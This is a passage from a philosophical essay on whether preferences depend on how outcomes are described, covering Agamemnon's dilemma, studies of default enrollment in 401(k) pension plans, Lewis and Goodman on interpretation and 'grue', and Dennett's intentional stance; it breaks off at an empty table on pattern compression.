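Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls preferences like his quasi-cyclical, because they would form a circle if we replaced each description with the act itself. Maurice could say that staying at home was cowardly on one occasion and not on another, but Agamemnon faces one set of options on one occasion, so no difference in the facts distinguishes his two descriptions.

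Bermúdez argues that people prefer things for reasons, and that a frame makes some reasons stand out and hides others. Someone facing a complicated decision ought to be sensitive to all the reasons that bear on it, and has to consider the decision under several frames to find them. They may be unable to discard all but one of these frames or to combine them into a larger one. If so, they will value the outcome differently under each frame as a result of deliberating well. Bermúdez answers the objection that only the outcome itself should matter by saying that nobody chooses between bare outcomes, because we always think of them under some description.

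The fact that we always think of an outcome under some description doesn't imply that its value should change with the description. Similarly, we always see a mountain from some position, but its height doesn't depend on where we stand.

Temptation is a more everyday case. Someone may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, yet prefer having resisted temptation to the drink, while knowing that the clear head and the resistance come together. Bermúdez thinks this explains how self-control can be rational. In a 1975 experiment by Mischel and Baker, children who could have a larger treat if they waited held out for about 13 minutes when they thought of marshmallows as puffy white clouds, and for about 5 when they thought of them as yummy and chewy. This shows that frames can change what people do, and for the better by their own standards. But Bermúdez suggests that resisting may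 be valuable as a virtue, or as a sign of future behavior. The description "a clear head" leaves out these facts about staying sober. Once we include them, we can explain the choice by giving staying sober a single value.

The same reply works against the Agamemnon example, and I think it is the strongest one. Each of his preferences compares part of one option with part of the other. The full options are to obey Artemis by killing his daughter or to spare his daughter by failing his fleet. He may prefer one, be indifferent, or have no preference between them, and none of these violates description invariance. Some commentators in the 2022 exchange said he has no preference, treating a conflict of values as a gap in a person's preferences that may later be filled. Agamemnon would then resemble the agent with no preference between pepperoni and anchovy.

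Bermúdez could insist that Agamemnon has no full description available, since Agamemnon can't combine the two frames. Suppose he acts on whichever frame he has in mind. A priest who speaks of Artemis's will could charge him a coin to arrange the sacrifice, and a friend who speaks of murder could charge him another to cancel it. He would be back where he started with two coins fewer, and they could do it again. If he keeps both descriptions in mind, as Bermúdez's rational agent does, neither can exploit him this way. But he then has to settle on one act, which is the same act under either description.

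Bermúdez's argument is stronger when it concerns deliberation. Commentators granted that the leading formal models don't show how to weigh conflicting values, because they assume that the agent's preferences are already complete. Considering a decision under several frames may help an agent find out what a full description should include. Agamemnon's description has to mention both Artemis and Iphigenia because he cares about both, and an observer who knew only that a man had killed a girl at an altar could not have written it.

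## Pension savings when the default changes

Agamemnon's choice is hard to describe because he cares about two things at once. A worker deciding whether to join a company pension plan mostly has to weigh money now against money later, but the decision can depend on what happens if they do nothing.

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a tax-favored retirement account funded from workers' wages. Workers who started before April 1, 1998 had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. The company enrolled everyone who started later unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a safe, low-return money market fund. Both groups could pay in up to 15%, choose among the same funds and change their minds at any time. Once workers had been in the job for a year, the company added 50 cents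 to each dollar they saved, on savings of up to 6% of their pay.

Madrian and Shea compared workers who had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Of those who started in the year before the change, 37% were in the plan, compared with 86% of those who started in the year after it. The new rules also let people join at once instead of waiting a year, but this seems to have mattered little. After 15 to 27 months, 48.7% of a group that had waited a year were in the plan, as were 49.4% of a group that could join sooner.

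The default also affected how people saved. Among the new hires, 61% had exactly the plan the company had set for them, although only about 1% of earlier workers had chosen it. The average contribution of those in the plan fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Much of this fall came from new savers who stayed at 3%. But Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about 12% of the new hires would have joined anyway and picked a different rate.

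As in the disease experiment, nobody faced both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least 86 − 37 = 49% of workers would follow whichever default they were given. If the outcomes are "in the plan" and "out of the plan", a utility function fits these workers only if it gives both outcomes the same value. Such indifference is hard to believe when the plan offers a tax break and, after a year, extra money from the company. So either these workers are incoherent relative to the two outcomes, or the description of what they chose should include the default.

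### Choice from a menu in a frame

Standard theory treats choice as a function of the menu alone. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, make it a function c(A, f) of a menu A and a frame f. For pension enrollment, A is {in, out} and f is the default. They require a frame to be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

In one of their examples, a person assigns each option x a utility u(x), and x gains a bonus β(x) when it is the default. The person keeps the default if u(x) + β(x) is at least as high as every other option's utility, and otherwise takes the option with the highest utility. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 for being in the plan and 8 for being out, and whichever option is the default gains a bonus of 3. If the company enrolls her, she stays in. If it doesn't, she stays out, because 8 + 3 is more than 10. In symbols, c(A, in) = in and c(A, out) = out.

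With these numbers, Ann prefers to be in the plan. If we swap the two utilities, she prefers to be out but makes the same choices. So we can't infer her preference from her behavior under the two defaults, even if we are sure the model is right.

Salant and Rubinstein warn that some information fits the notation c(A, f) without being a frame. For example, a matchmaker might pick a man from a set A for a woman f. Matching the same man to a different woman is a different outcome, and a rational matchmaker would care about the difference. We have to decide that f is irrelevant before we call it a frame.

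### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a ranking that respects a person's choices even when they conflict. It puts x above y (written x P* y) if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. A worker who would join under either default ranks "in" above "out". Ann joins under only one of the defaults, so neither option ranks above the other for her. The ranking never puts an option she would choose from a menu below another option on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property makes fewer distinctions.

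The ranking also has no cycles, however strange the choices:

1. Suppose that x₁ ranks above x₂, x₂ above x₃ and so on, until xₙ ranks above x₁.
2. Offer the person all n options at once. They have to choose one of them, or "nothing" if that is among the options.
3. Another option in the circle ranks above the one they chose. That option was available, so by definition they could not have made this choice.

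We can apply this to Maurice, who chose home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. Suppose he chooses Rome when all three are available. He has then chosen each of home and Rome when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other. Rome still ranks above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home. This removes the cycle, but the ranking isn't transitive, and it depends on knowing what he chooses from all three options. If we knew only his three choices between pairs, the cycle would remain.

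The ranking can lose nearly all its content when frames have strong effects. Salant and Rubinstein describe a consumer who multiplies each product's weight by its number of advertisements and buys the product with the highest result. If a good product has a weight of 10 and a bad one has a weight of 1, the consumer buys the bad one when it has eleven advertisements and the good one has one. Enough advertising can sell any product, so no product ranks above any other. Yet an observer who counted the advertisements could work out the consumer's weights from the point at which the choice flips. The ranking loses this information because it depends only on whether some frame leads to a choice.

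Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusing conditions. This can restore a clear ranking, but we can't determine which choices to exclude from the choices alone. If we count only choices made under automatic enrollment, Ann prefers to be in the plan, and if we count only choices made without it, she prefers to be out. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same problem for someone who chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. One analyst might trust the earlier choice because it is calmer, while another might trust the later one because people appreciate a reward only when it is close.

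They also acknowledge the need to separate the frame from the option. If every feature of a decision counted as part of the option, choices would give us little guidance, as we saw when we labelled options by menu. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red when a planner picks it for you, but "the plan I was in unless I opted out" refers to the worker's own decision, so on this test the default is part of the frame.

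The test's answer is harder to accept in Maurice's case. If a friend decides that Maurice will stay at home, Maurice hasn't turned down the mountains, so staying isn't cowardly. The test therefore treats his two ways of staying at home as one option, although the difference between them was his whole reason for going mountaineering. The test suits a planner who uses people's choices as a guide to deciding for them, but Maurice is deciding for himself and has no reason to adopt it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line differently and say that their method works wherever analysts draw it.

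### Workers who go against the default

Even this ranking requires knowing what each worker would do under both defaults, and the company's records show only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to learn about preferences from such records. For example, 90% of workers might be in the plan when enrollment is the default, and 50% when it isn't.

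1. When the default is to stay out, 50% join anyway. If a default can only pull people towards itself, these workers would also be in the plan under automatic enrollment.
2. When the default is to be in, 10% opt out. By the same reasoning, they would also stay out if they had to sign up.
3. So 50% would be in under both defaults and 10% out under both. The other 40% follow the default.
4. The consistent workers make up 60% of the total, and 50/60, or 83%, of them choose to be in the plan. If consistent workers choose what they prefer, 83% of them prefer to be in.

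Let p be the share who join when they have to sign up, and q the share who stay in when the company enrolls them. The consistent share is p + (1 − q), and the share of consistent workers who prefer to be in the plan is

p / (p + 1 − q)

Goldin and Reck applied this to data from Madrian and Shea's company. With p = 49.1% and q = 85.9%, 63.2% of workers are consistent, and 77.7% of those prefer to be in the plan. Their value of p is higher than the 37% that Madrian and Shea found after 3 to 15 months. Workers who have to sign up often do so later, so who counts as consistent depends partly on when we measure enrollment. With p = 37% and q = 86%, only 51% are consistent, and 73% of those prefer to be in the plan.

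The method rests on four assumptions:

- What a worker prefers doesn't depend on the default. Goldin and Reck's example of a feature that fails this condition is the season, because someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer has different preferences at different times of year.
- The default a worker gets is unrelated to how that worker would choose. Here it depended on the date of hire, and workers hired before and after the change were similar in pay, age, sex and race.
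- Workers who make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose. This fails if a bias affects both choices equally, as when someone is too impatient to save under either default.
- The default pulls everyone in the same direction.

If the last assumption fails, the estimate moves towards one half. Suppose 5% of the workers in our example are contrarians who always reject the default. They make up 5 points of the 50% who sign up and 5 points of the 10% who opt out. That leaves 45% who are always in and 5% who are always out, so 90% of consistent workers prefer to be in the plan, rather than the estimated 83%. That estimate is therefore a minimum, as is Goldin and Reck's 77.7%.

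### What the others prefer

We know much less about the 40% who follow the default. The share of the workforce that prefers to be in the plan could be anywhere from 50%, if all of them would rather be out, to 90%, if all of them would rather be in. For the real company, the range is 49.1% to 85.9%. If we allow for contrarians, we can say only that at least 35% of its workers prefer to be in.

To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck need a theory of why some workers, the followers, keep whatever default they are given. If following the default has nothing to do with preferences, 77.7% of followers also prefer to be in the plan. But groups of workers who were more consistent were also more likely to prefer the plan, which suggests that followers like it less. When Goldin and Reck matched workers by pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 70.9% of followers and 75.0% of all workers prefer to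 be in. In another model, workers keep the default when too little is at stake to justify the effort of deciding. Under this model, the estimates are 56.1% of followers and 69.2% of all workers. A majority prefers the plan in each case, but among followers the size of the majority depends heavily on the theory.

They also suggest varying how easy it is to decide. In their hypothetical example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. With an easier decision, the figures are 45% and 50%. The share of customers who choose consistently rises from 75% to 95%, and the share who consistently allow the use of their data rises from 40% to 45%. So only a quarter of the customers who became consistent want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along. This is evidence about people who respond to an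 easier decision, but not direct evidence about the last 5%, who still follow the default.

Workers can reconsider the default over time. Madrian and Shea found that those who opted out did so in the first month, and that participation then stayed at about 85%. The share of workers who were in the plan but had changed their fund or contribution rate rose from 7% to 37% over 15 months. Madrian and Shea infer that most people want to save through the plan and had put off joining under the old rules. They also discuss the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. If owning an account made workers want one, they stayed because the default changed their preferences, not because they already wanted to save through the plan.

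All these estimates treat "in the plan" as one option, although it covers both 3% of pay in a money market fund and 15% in stocks. We can apply the same formula to a finer option, the exact plan that the company set as the default. About 1% of workers chose it when they had to sign up, and 61% kept it when the company enrolled them. For this option, only 1 + 39 = 40% of workers are consistent, and 1 in 40 of those prefers the default plan. So a large majority of consistent workers may want to be in a plan while hardly any want the one the company gave them, a difference that enrollment data alone would not show.

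### A rational agent inside the worker

Some economists doubt that people who follow the default have a preference to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat departures from standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they find problematic as both psychology and philosophy.

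In the model of Ann's choices, we assigned the utilities to the inner agent and the bonus for the default to the shell. Salant and Rubinstein give an example of how hard it is to infer such a division from choices. A person looks at only the first few options in some order of attention and picks the best of them by some order of preference. Over all the frames, a ranking based on these choices puts one option above another only if it comes earlier in both orders, and swapping the two orders leaves the ranking unchanged. An observer who sees only which options the person sometimes chooses can't tell which order is preference and which is attention.

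This criticism partly applies to Goldin and Reck. They define a preference as how well an option serves a person's objectives, "whatever those may be", and assume that everyone strictly prefers one option, including those who follow the default. They also say that readers can use only the estimate for consistent people if they think inconsistent people have no preferences worth counting. But workers are consistent only relative to the frames we have tried. A worker who joins under either default might still change her mind if the form were longer or a colleague had just complained about the plan, so testing more frames can shrink the consistent group but never enlarge it.

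Bernheim and Rangel avoid assuming an inner agent by defining welfare through choice. On their view, choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal underlying preferences. But a company can't use their ranking to decide what to do for Ann. If they exclude some of her choices to get an answer, they need a reason to trust the others more. Saying that she was thinking clearly when she made them would bring back much of what Infante and his colleagues object to.

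Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns how their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that the structural notion lets us make sense of corrected preferences without an inner agent. For example, we might say that Ann should be in the plan because she worries about being poor in old age, wants the company's money and can spare 3% of her pay. She has these attitudes now, so we don't need to imagine what an inner agent would do. But if she cares about having money both now and later and has never decided how much each matters, being in the plan and staying out may fit her attitudes equally well, and there may be no answer until she makes up her mind.

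### When the default is advice

A worker who knows little about pensions might take the default as a recommendation from the company. Her beliefs would then differ under the two defaults but her goals would be the same, as with the shopper who learns something from a label on beef.

If the default is informative, each method has to treat it differently than before. Bernheim and Rangel define the menu by the objective information a person has about the options, so the two groups of workers face different menus and their choices don't conflict. Goldin and Reck's first assumption fails, and they say that standard revealed preference is then enough, which means that workers prefer whatever they chose. The 40% who looked incoherent now look coherent, although their behavior hasn't changed.

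It is unclear whether workers read the default as advice. Madrian and Shea found that, among workers hired before the change, those who joined the plan after it were much more likely to use the money market fund than those who had joined earlier. The company hadn't enrolled these later joiners automatically, so they had to pick the fund themselves, and Madrian and Shea think the best explanation is that they took the new default as advice. But people who join late may also be more cautious or know less about investing. Goldin and Reck cite contrary evidence that workers the company hadn't enrolled automatically did not move towards the 3% contribution rate. The two findings are compatible, because a worker could trust the company's choice of fund and ignore its choice of rate. Neither finding shows that workers took the default as advice to join.

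The participation figures give a rough check of whether existing workers read the new default as advice to join. If they had, those exposed to it for longer should have joined more often. Participation was 48.7% in June 1998, three months after the change, and only slightly higher, at 49.4%, a year later among workers who had been in the job equally long. But the company had addressed the default only to new hires, and existing workers may not have thought it applied to them.

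If all of the 40% in our example were following advice, we would have to judge that advice to say what they would prefer with good information. If it was sound, their choices under automatic enrollment are the better guide, and 90% of workers prefer to be in the plan. If it was misleading, their choices without it are the better guide, and 50% of workers prefer to be in the plan. Setting the default by coin toss could separate the effect of advice from that of the default itself, as with the disease wordings, but we would still have to ask whether the workers who followed a random default have a preference at all.

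## Strange desires and the limits on interpretation

The pension records left it unclear what workers wanted, partly because each worker appeared under only one default. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) raises a problem that would remain even if we knew everything a person does and everything they would do in other circumstances. He considers someone who seems to want a long life. We could instead read her as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

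Suppose she was born on a Tuesday and knows it. Both desires then give her the same reasons to wear a seat belt and see a doctor. Showing her a hospital record that puts her birth on a Monday may not tell us which desire she has. If she carries on as before and never counts weeks, she might have the ordinary desire, but she would do the same if she had the strange one and believed that the record was a mistake.

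We can always make this excuse work:

1. The ordinary reading gives each possible world a probability and a value. The value depends on how long she lives there and not on her birthday.
2. Pair each world where she was born on a Monday with one where she was born on another day, but where she observes the same things, does the same things and lives equally long. Such a world always exists, because records and relatives can be wrong.
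3. Move the probability of every Monday world to its partner. Every action keeps the same expected value, whatever evidence she has seen.
4. She now gives no probability to a Monday birth, so adding the strange clause to her desire changes no expected value.

The strange desire therefore fits everything she does or would do, as long as we also attribute to her a stubborn belief about her birthday. If she says "I was born on a Monday", we can treat this as another action and suppose she expects some good to come of making those sounds.

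### Solving for Karl

Lewis had set out the general problem nine years earlier. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what he would do if things were different, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words. He asks how the physical facts determine the rest. His answer is a set of six principles that an interpretation of Karl should satisfy as well as it can. Four of them concern Karl's language. The other two are:

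- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the things he could do at a given moment, the one he actually does should have the highest expected utility.
- **Charity.** Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing. We judge this by our own standards, but allow that he may have learned to like raw eel.

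The principle of rationalization requires coherence, but Lewis uses it to find Karl's desires, not to test them. If we choose Karl's desires to make his behavior coherent, we haven't discovered that he is coherent. Lewis does think it is an empirical claim that almost every human fits the principles taken together. But most of that claim's content has to come from charity, since any behavior fits some utility function.

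Lewis proved in 1983 that rationalizing a person's behavior does little to determine their beliefs and desires. Two worlds are equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. An interpretation assigns each world w a probability C(w) and a value V(w), and the expected value of an action depends on sums of C(w)V(w) over equivalent worlds. Swapping both numbers between two equivalent worlds changes none of these sums.

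*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) shows how odd a reinterpretation of someone's beliefs and desires can be, using the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. On the ordinary reading, she is 99% sure that the soup will stay soup when nobody is looking, which she values at 10, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will turn into a kangaroo, which she values at 0, so ordering has an expected value of 9.9. If we swap the two outcomes in both her beliefs and her desires, she is 99% sure that the soup will turn into a kangaroo, and that is what she wants, so ordering still has an expected value of 9.9. Her insistence that she wants ordinary mushroom soup also fits this reading if she thinks "ordinary mushroom soup" is the name for the kind that turns into kangaroos.

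Lewis relies on charity to exclude such readings. In 1983 he adds that a charitable interpreter will presume that people want long lives rather than the Monday alternative, and believe that emeralds are green rather than "grue".

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We can define it, with a companion word "bleen", by choosing a date:

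| | Green gem | Blue gem |
|---|---|---|
| First examined before 2030 | grue | bleen |
| First examined in 2030 or later | bleen | grue |

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit all the evidence. But the first predicts that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

It is tempting to reject "grue" because its definition mentions a date. But suppose that a people had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" and met our words for the first time. Reading the table the other way, they would define them like this:

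- A gem is green if someone first examined it before 2030 and it is grue, or if not and it is bleen.
- A gem is blue if someone first examined it before 2030 and it is bleen, or if not and it is grue.

To them, our color words are defined using a date and theirs are not. To translate either vocabulary into the other, we keep the colors the same before 2030 and swap them afterwards. Applying this rule twice returns the original vocabulary, so neither is more basic. Any objection to the form of their definitions applies equally to ours when ours are written in their language.

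We can't respond by treating all such words alike. Weatherson points out in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* that we could define "gred" for red and a similar word for any other color. If past emeralds supported the generalizations for every color equally, they would give us no reason to expect the next emerald to be any particular color. The same would hold for every other prediction from experience. So some properties must be better suited to prediction than others, even if we don't know what makes them so.

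### Two gem collectors

The same symmetry holds for utility functions. Gwen and Blake collect gems. A dealer regularly offers each of them a choice between a green gem and a blue gem, neither of which has been examined before. Gwen always takes the green gem. Blake takes the green gem until the end of 2029 and the blue gem from then on.

| Outcomes | Gwen | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Green, blue | coherent | incoherent |
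| Grue, bleen | incoherent | coherent |

Whether Blake or Gwen counts as coherent depends on the vocabulary we use to describe the outcomes. If the outcomes are green and blue, Blake has chosen each over the other, and only a constant utility function fits his choices. If they are grue and bleen, Blake always takes the grue gem, and Gwen changes her mind in 2030. Both descriptions have two outcomes and neither refines the other, so we can't prefer one for being more or less detailed. If we record both the color and the date, both collectors are coherent, as the refinement lemma requires.

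Whether Gwen or Blake has the simpler utility function depends on the vocabulary. In terms of green and blue, Gwen's function gives 1 to green gems and 0 to blue ones, while Blake's gives 1 to gems that are green and examined before 2030 or blue and examined later. In terms of grue and bleen, Blake's function gives 1 to grue gems and 0 to bleen ones, and Gwen's has to mention a date. People using either vocabulary can follow the advice to "use the simple description", but they will reach opposite conclusions. An observer who considers shorter utility functions more probable has the same problem, because a function's length depends on the language.

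In discussing laws of nature, Lewis noticed that we can make any complicated theory short if we may coin any word we like. We can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, and the theory becomes "everything is F". Similarly, we could coin a word for the histories in which Blake does exactly what he does, and a utility function that rewards only those histories would be just as short.

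### Divisions in the world

Lewis thinks the world itself supplies the missing standard. He uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties. A small minority of properties are natural, which means that things that share them resemble one another and have similar causal powers. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, having a negative charge is far more natural than the property of either having a negative charge or being part of a spoon. Naturalness comes in degrees. On what Drobňák (2017) describes as the standard reading, a property is more natural if it can be defined more briefly in terms of fundamental properties.

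Lewis calls natural properties more "eligible" as the content of a thought than less natural ones, and things can be more or less eligible too. The density and chemical makeup of matter change abruptly at the boundary of his cat Bruce. A cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce has no such boundary, so it is a much worse candidate for what someone wants when they want to stroke the cat.

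This is a presumption that evidence can defeat. Lewis borrows an example from Saul Kripke, in which "quadding" is the same as adding for small numbers but gives 5 when a number is too large. Everything you have done so far may fit either operation. Lewis says that you intend to add, because quadding is less natural and nothing you have done counts in its favor. But you could decide to start quadding tomorrow, and then you would intend to quadd. In the same way, someone could really have the Monday desire, but they would have to do something to show it before we attributed it to them over the ordinary one.

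Lewis doesn't claim that eligibility settles every case. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also asks for the scheme that best interprets Karl's whole kind, much as we read a faulty calculator's memory by how calculators of that model normally work. If several schemes tie for best but assign Karl different desires, to that extent there is no fact about what he wants.

### Habits and reasons

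Goodman instead appealed to entrenchment. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in many past predictions. This breaks the symmetry, since the two words have different histories even though their definitions mirror each other. It also avoids one kind of circularity, because our habits with color words were in place before we met Blake. But people with a history of using "grue" would be equally entitled to call Blake coherent and Gwen incoherent, so the choice of variables depends on the observer's community. Also, all uses of "green" so far came before 2030 and would look the same if the word had meant grue all along, so we can't learn from them how to apply the word to a gem in 2031.

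A different kind of answer limits what people can intelligibly want. In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thinks we won't understand him until he tells us what is desirable about having the mud. A potter could tell us. The person with the Monday desire would have to say what is good about an even number of weeks.

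This test excludes some desires that naturalness allows. Schwarz remarks that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup, and by length of definition it may even be more natural, because its definition needn't mention mushrooms. The test also allows some desires that naturalness counts against. We can understand a collector who wants banknotes whose serial numbers read the same backwards, although such notes have little else in common. But the test requires an account of what is worth wanting, which Broome also needed to decide whether Maurice could split his outcomes. That account must also suit the creature. A wasp that builds its nest from mud can't answer Anscombe's question, but we easily understand what it wants the mud for.

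### What naturalness adds

Schwarz argues that Lewis could have dropped naturalness from his theory without much damage. We already presume that people don't have a basic desire for mud, and the same kind of presumption excludes a desire for soup that becomes a kangaroo, which is even more unusual. Lewis thought it was ultimately up to fundamental physics to discover the natural properties. If these properties limit what people can want, then physics settles what Mary desires, and Schwarz doubts that our ordinary understanding of people implies this.

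He would replace the general principle with a list of specific presumptions, such as that people don't want mud for its own sake. The list may be enough for interpreting people, whom we know well. But we have to extend it whenever we meet a desire it doesn't cover, and we can extend any list in more than one way, so Goodman's problem applies to the list too.

Weatherson accepts that naturalness matters but thinks Lewis used the term for two different things. Some properties are natural in the sense that they appear in the laws of physics and make things objectively similar. Others are natural in the sense that we can reasonably use them to generalize from past cases without first learning that they are suitable for this. Colors are natural in the second sense but play no central role in physics. Being an electron is fundamental, but Weatherson suspects that we can't reasonably generalize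 from one electron to the next unless we already know that this property is fundamental. He argues that Lewis's theory of interpretation needs the second sense. We interpret a speaker as believing that emeralds are green rather than grue because her evidence makes only the first belief reasonable.

On this view, naturalness affects what people mean only because it affects what is rational to think. Weatherson leaves open where naturalness comes from. It might reflect which properties regularly occur together in the world or how human beings generalize, and the second option would bring us back to Goodman. It is less clear how the argument applies to desires, because the evidence makes it unreasonable to expect a blue emerald in 2031, but no evidence about gems makes it unreasonable to want one. Schwarz later observes that Lewis says very little about how naturalness is supposed to constrain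 a person's utility function.

The two also disagree with other readers about what Lewis meant. Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if we are free to choose what its words refer to. Lewis replied that words tend to refer to natural properties, a view now called reference magnetism. *Against Magnetism* (Schwarz 2013) argues that Lewis never held this view. Schwarz thinks Lewis was answering Putnam on Putnam's own terms, and that for Lewis words get their meaning from conventions, which rest on beliefs and desires. Weatherson takes a middle position, treating reference magnetism as a useful rule of thumb that often agrees with Lewis's real theory.

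Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis’s Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, reply by citing Lewis's letters. In 2001 he wrote that, apart from trivial cases, fairly determinate content of thought or language "requires reference magnetism". Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that this is compatible with an indirect influence through thought, though he concedes that a footnote in another of Lewis's papers counts against his own reading. We don't need to settle this for the Monday desire, because both sides agree that Lewis used naturalness to limit what people can believe and want. Another letter bears more directly on whether he was right to do so. In 1991, after a critic persuaded him that he hadn't refuted Putnam, Lewis wrote that he would settle for a draw, since that left him free to go on as before. Someone who denies that the world has natural divisions can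 presumably claim the same draw.

### A test in either vocabulary

Lewis warns against identifying natural properties as the ones people think about. This would be circular, because we needed natural properties to work out what people think about. For the same reason, a test for natural variables can help us judge Blake only if it doesn't use Blake's choices. The test must also give the same answer to people who speak of green and people who speak of grue, and it must rule out some variables.

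Counting the words in a definition fails the second condition. A better candidate is to ask what each variable lets us predict about other things. Suppose we have a gem, a light meter and a calendar. If we know that the gem is green, we can predict the meter's reading, and learning when someone first examined the gem adds nothing. If we know only that it is grue, we also need that date. This doesn't depend on our choice of words, because speakers of the other language would need the date too. By the same standard, we can predict the cost of someone's pension from how long she will live, but if we know only that the Monday desire will be satisfied in her case, we also need her birthday.

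A defender of grue could define a matching word for the readings, so that "ligh" means high before 2030 and low afterwards. We could then predict whether the reading is ligh from whether the gem is grue, without knowing the date. But telling whether a reading is ligh requires looking at the calendar as well as the meter. So the test assumes that the gem, the meter and the calendar are separate things, and that a variable belonging to one of them shouldn't need information from another. This is a much weaker assumption than that green is more natural than grue, although it is still an assumption about how to divide up the world. Natural latents, variables that can be inferred from each of several parts of a system, are a more precise proposal along these lines.

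If green passes such a test and grue fails, we have a reason to describe gems by color that doesn't come from our habits or from Blake's behavior. Blake is then incoherent relative to a natural description, but this doesn't show that he cares about color. He may have read Goodman and told his dealer years ago that he was collecting grue gems. If so, he has done what Lewis requires of someone with an unnatural aim, and describing his choices by color would misrepresent that aim.

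## A chess program described as physics, as code and as a player

Blake's dealer could describe gems by color or as grue and bleen, but under either description Blake was after something. With a chess program we can do without even that assumption, because we can predict its moves without mentioning aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do next:

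- From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a pointless labor.
- From the design stance, we read the program and follow its instructions. What the machine is made of doesn't matter, as long as nothing breaks.
- From the intentional stance, we ask which move would be most reasonable, given the goals and rules of chess and what the computer knows about the position.

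From the design stance we assume that the parts work, and from the intentional stance we also assume that the design is good. Dennett thinks the choice between stances is practical. An opponent can take the intentional stance, a programmer the design stance and a repairer the physical stance without contradicting one another. He wrote that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the code, so treating the computer as a player was an opponent's best hope of beating it.

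The intentional stance treats the computer as coherent relative to outcomes such as checkmate. As with Lewis's principle of rationalization, we assume this coherence to interpret the computer and haven't tested it. Strictly, the assumption is false for any program that blunders. Suppose a program plays a fixed opponent, loses from one position where it could have won, and wins from another where it could have lost. By the reasoning in Wentworth's toy theorem, only a utility function that values wins and losses equally fits both games. We would still predict most of the program's moves better by supposing that it wants to win. The description "player" therefore has to allow for errors to be useful.

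### What the Martians miss

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that belief is perfectly objective, but we can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it works. We attribute to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and lower our estimate of its rationality when it doesn't behave as we predicted. The stance works for people, birds and even clams, which keep their shells closed until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. It also works for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An electrician explained lightning to Dennett in the same way, saying that it always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best.

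If the stance works even for lightning, it may be only a shortcut for observers who can't do the physics. Dennett tests this idea by imagining Martians who can. They see brokers and buildings as clouds of subatomic particles, and they can predict days in advance the ink marks on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to treat anyone as having beliefs, which might seem to imply that from their point of view we have none.

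Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. A broker who orders shares by phone could have moved his fingers differently or chosen other words, and the market would have responded in the same way. "He ordered the shares" is therefore a coarse-graining that covers all these different particle movements and predicts what happens next.

The Martians could discover that these finger movements are interchangeable without taking our point of view. They could simulate the call with many different movements and find that the ink marks hardly changed. So the interchangeability is a fact about the world. But the Martians don't need this fact to predict a single day, because they can already calculate that day exactly. A coarse description can therefore be accurate even if a given observer gains nothing by using it.

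### Patterns shorter than a list

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is really there. It shows six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made every frame by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form a row of black bars, and then adding noise, more to some frames than to others. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, and in another the noise hides them completely.

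We can always send someone a frame by listing the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit might take fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

He doesn't calculate the savings, but we can. If a share p of the dots has the wrong color, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). We also need a short description of the bars, which is the same for every frame.

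| Share of dots with the wrong color | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits in the full list |
|---|---|---|
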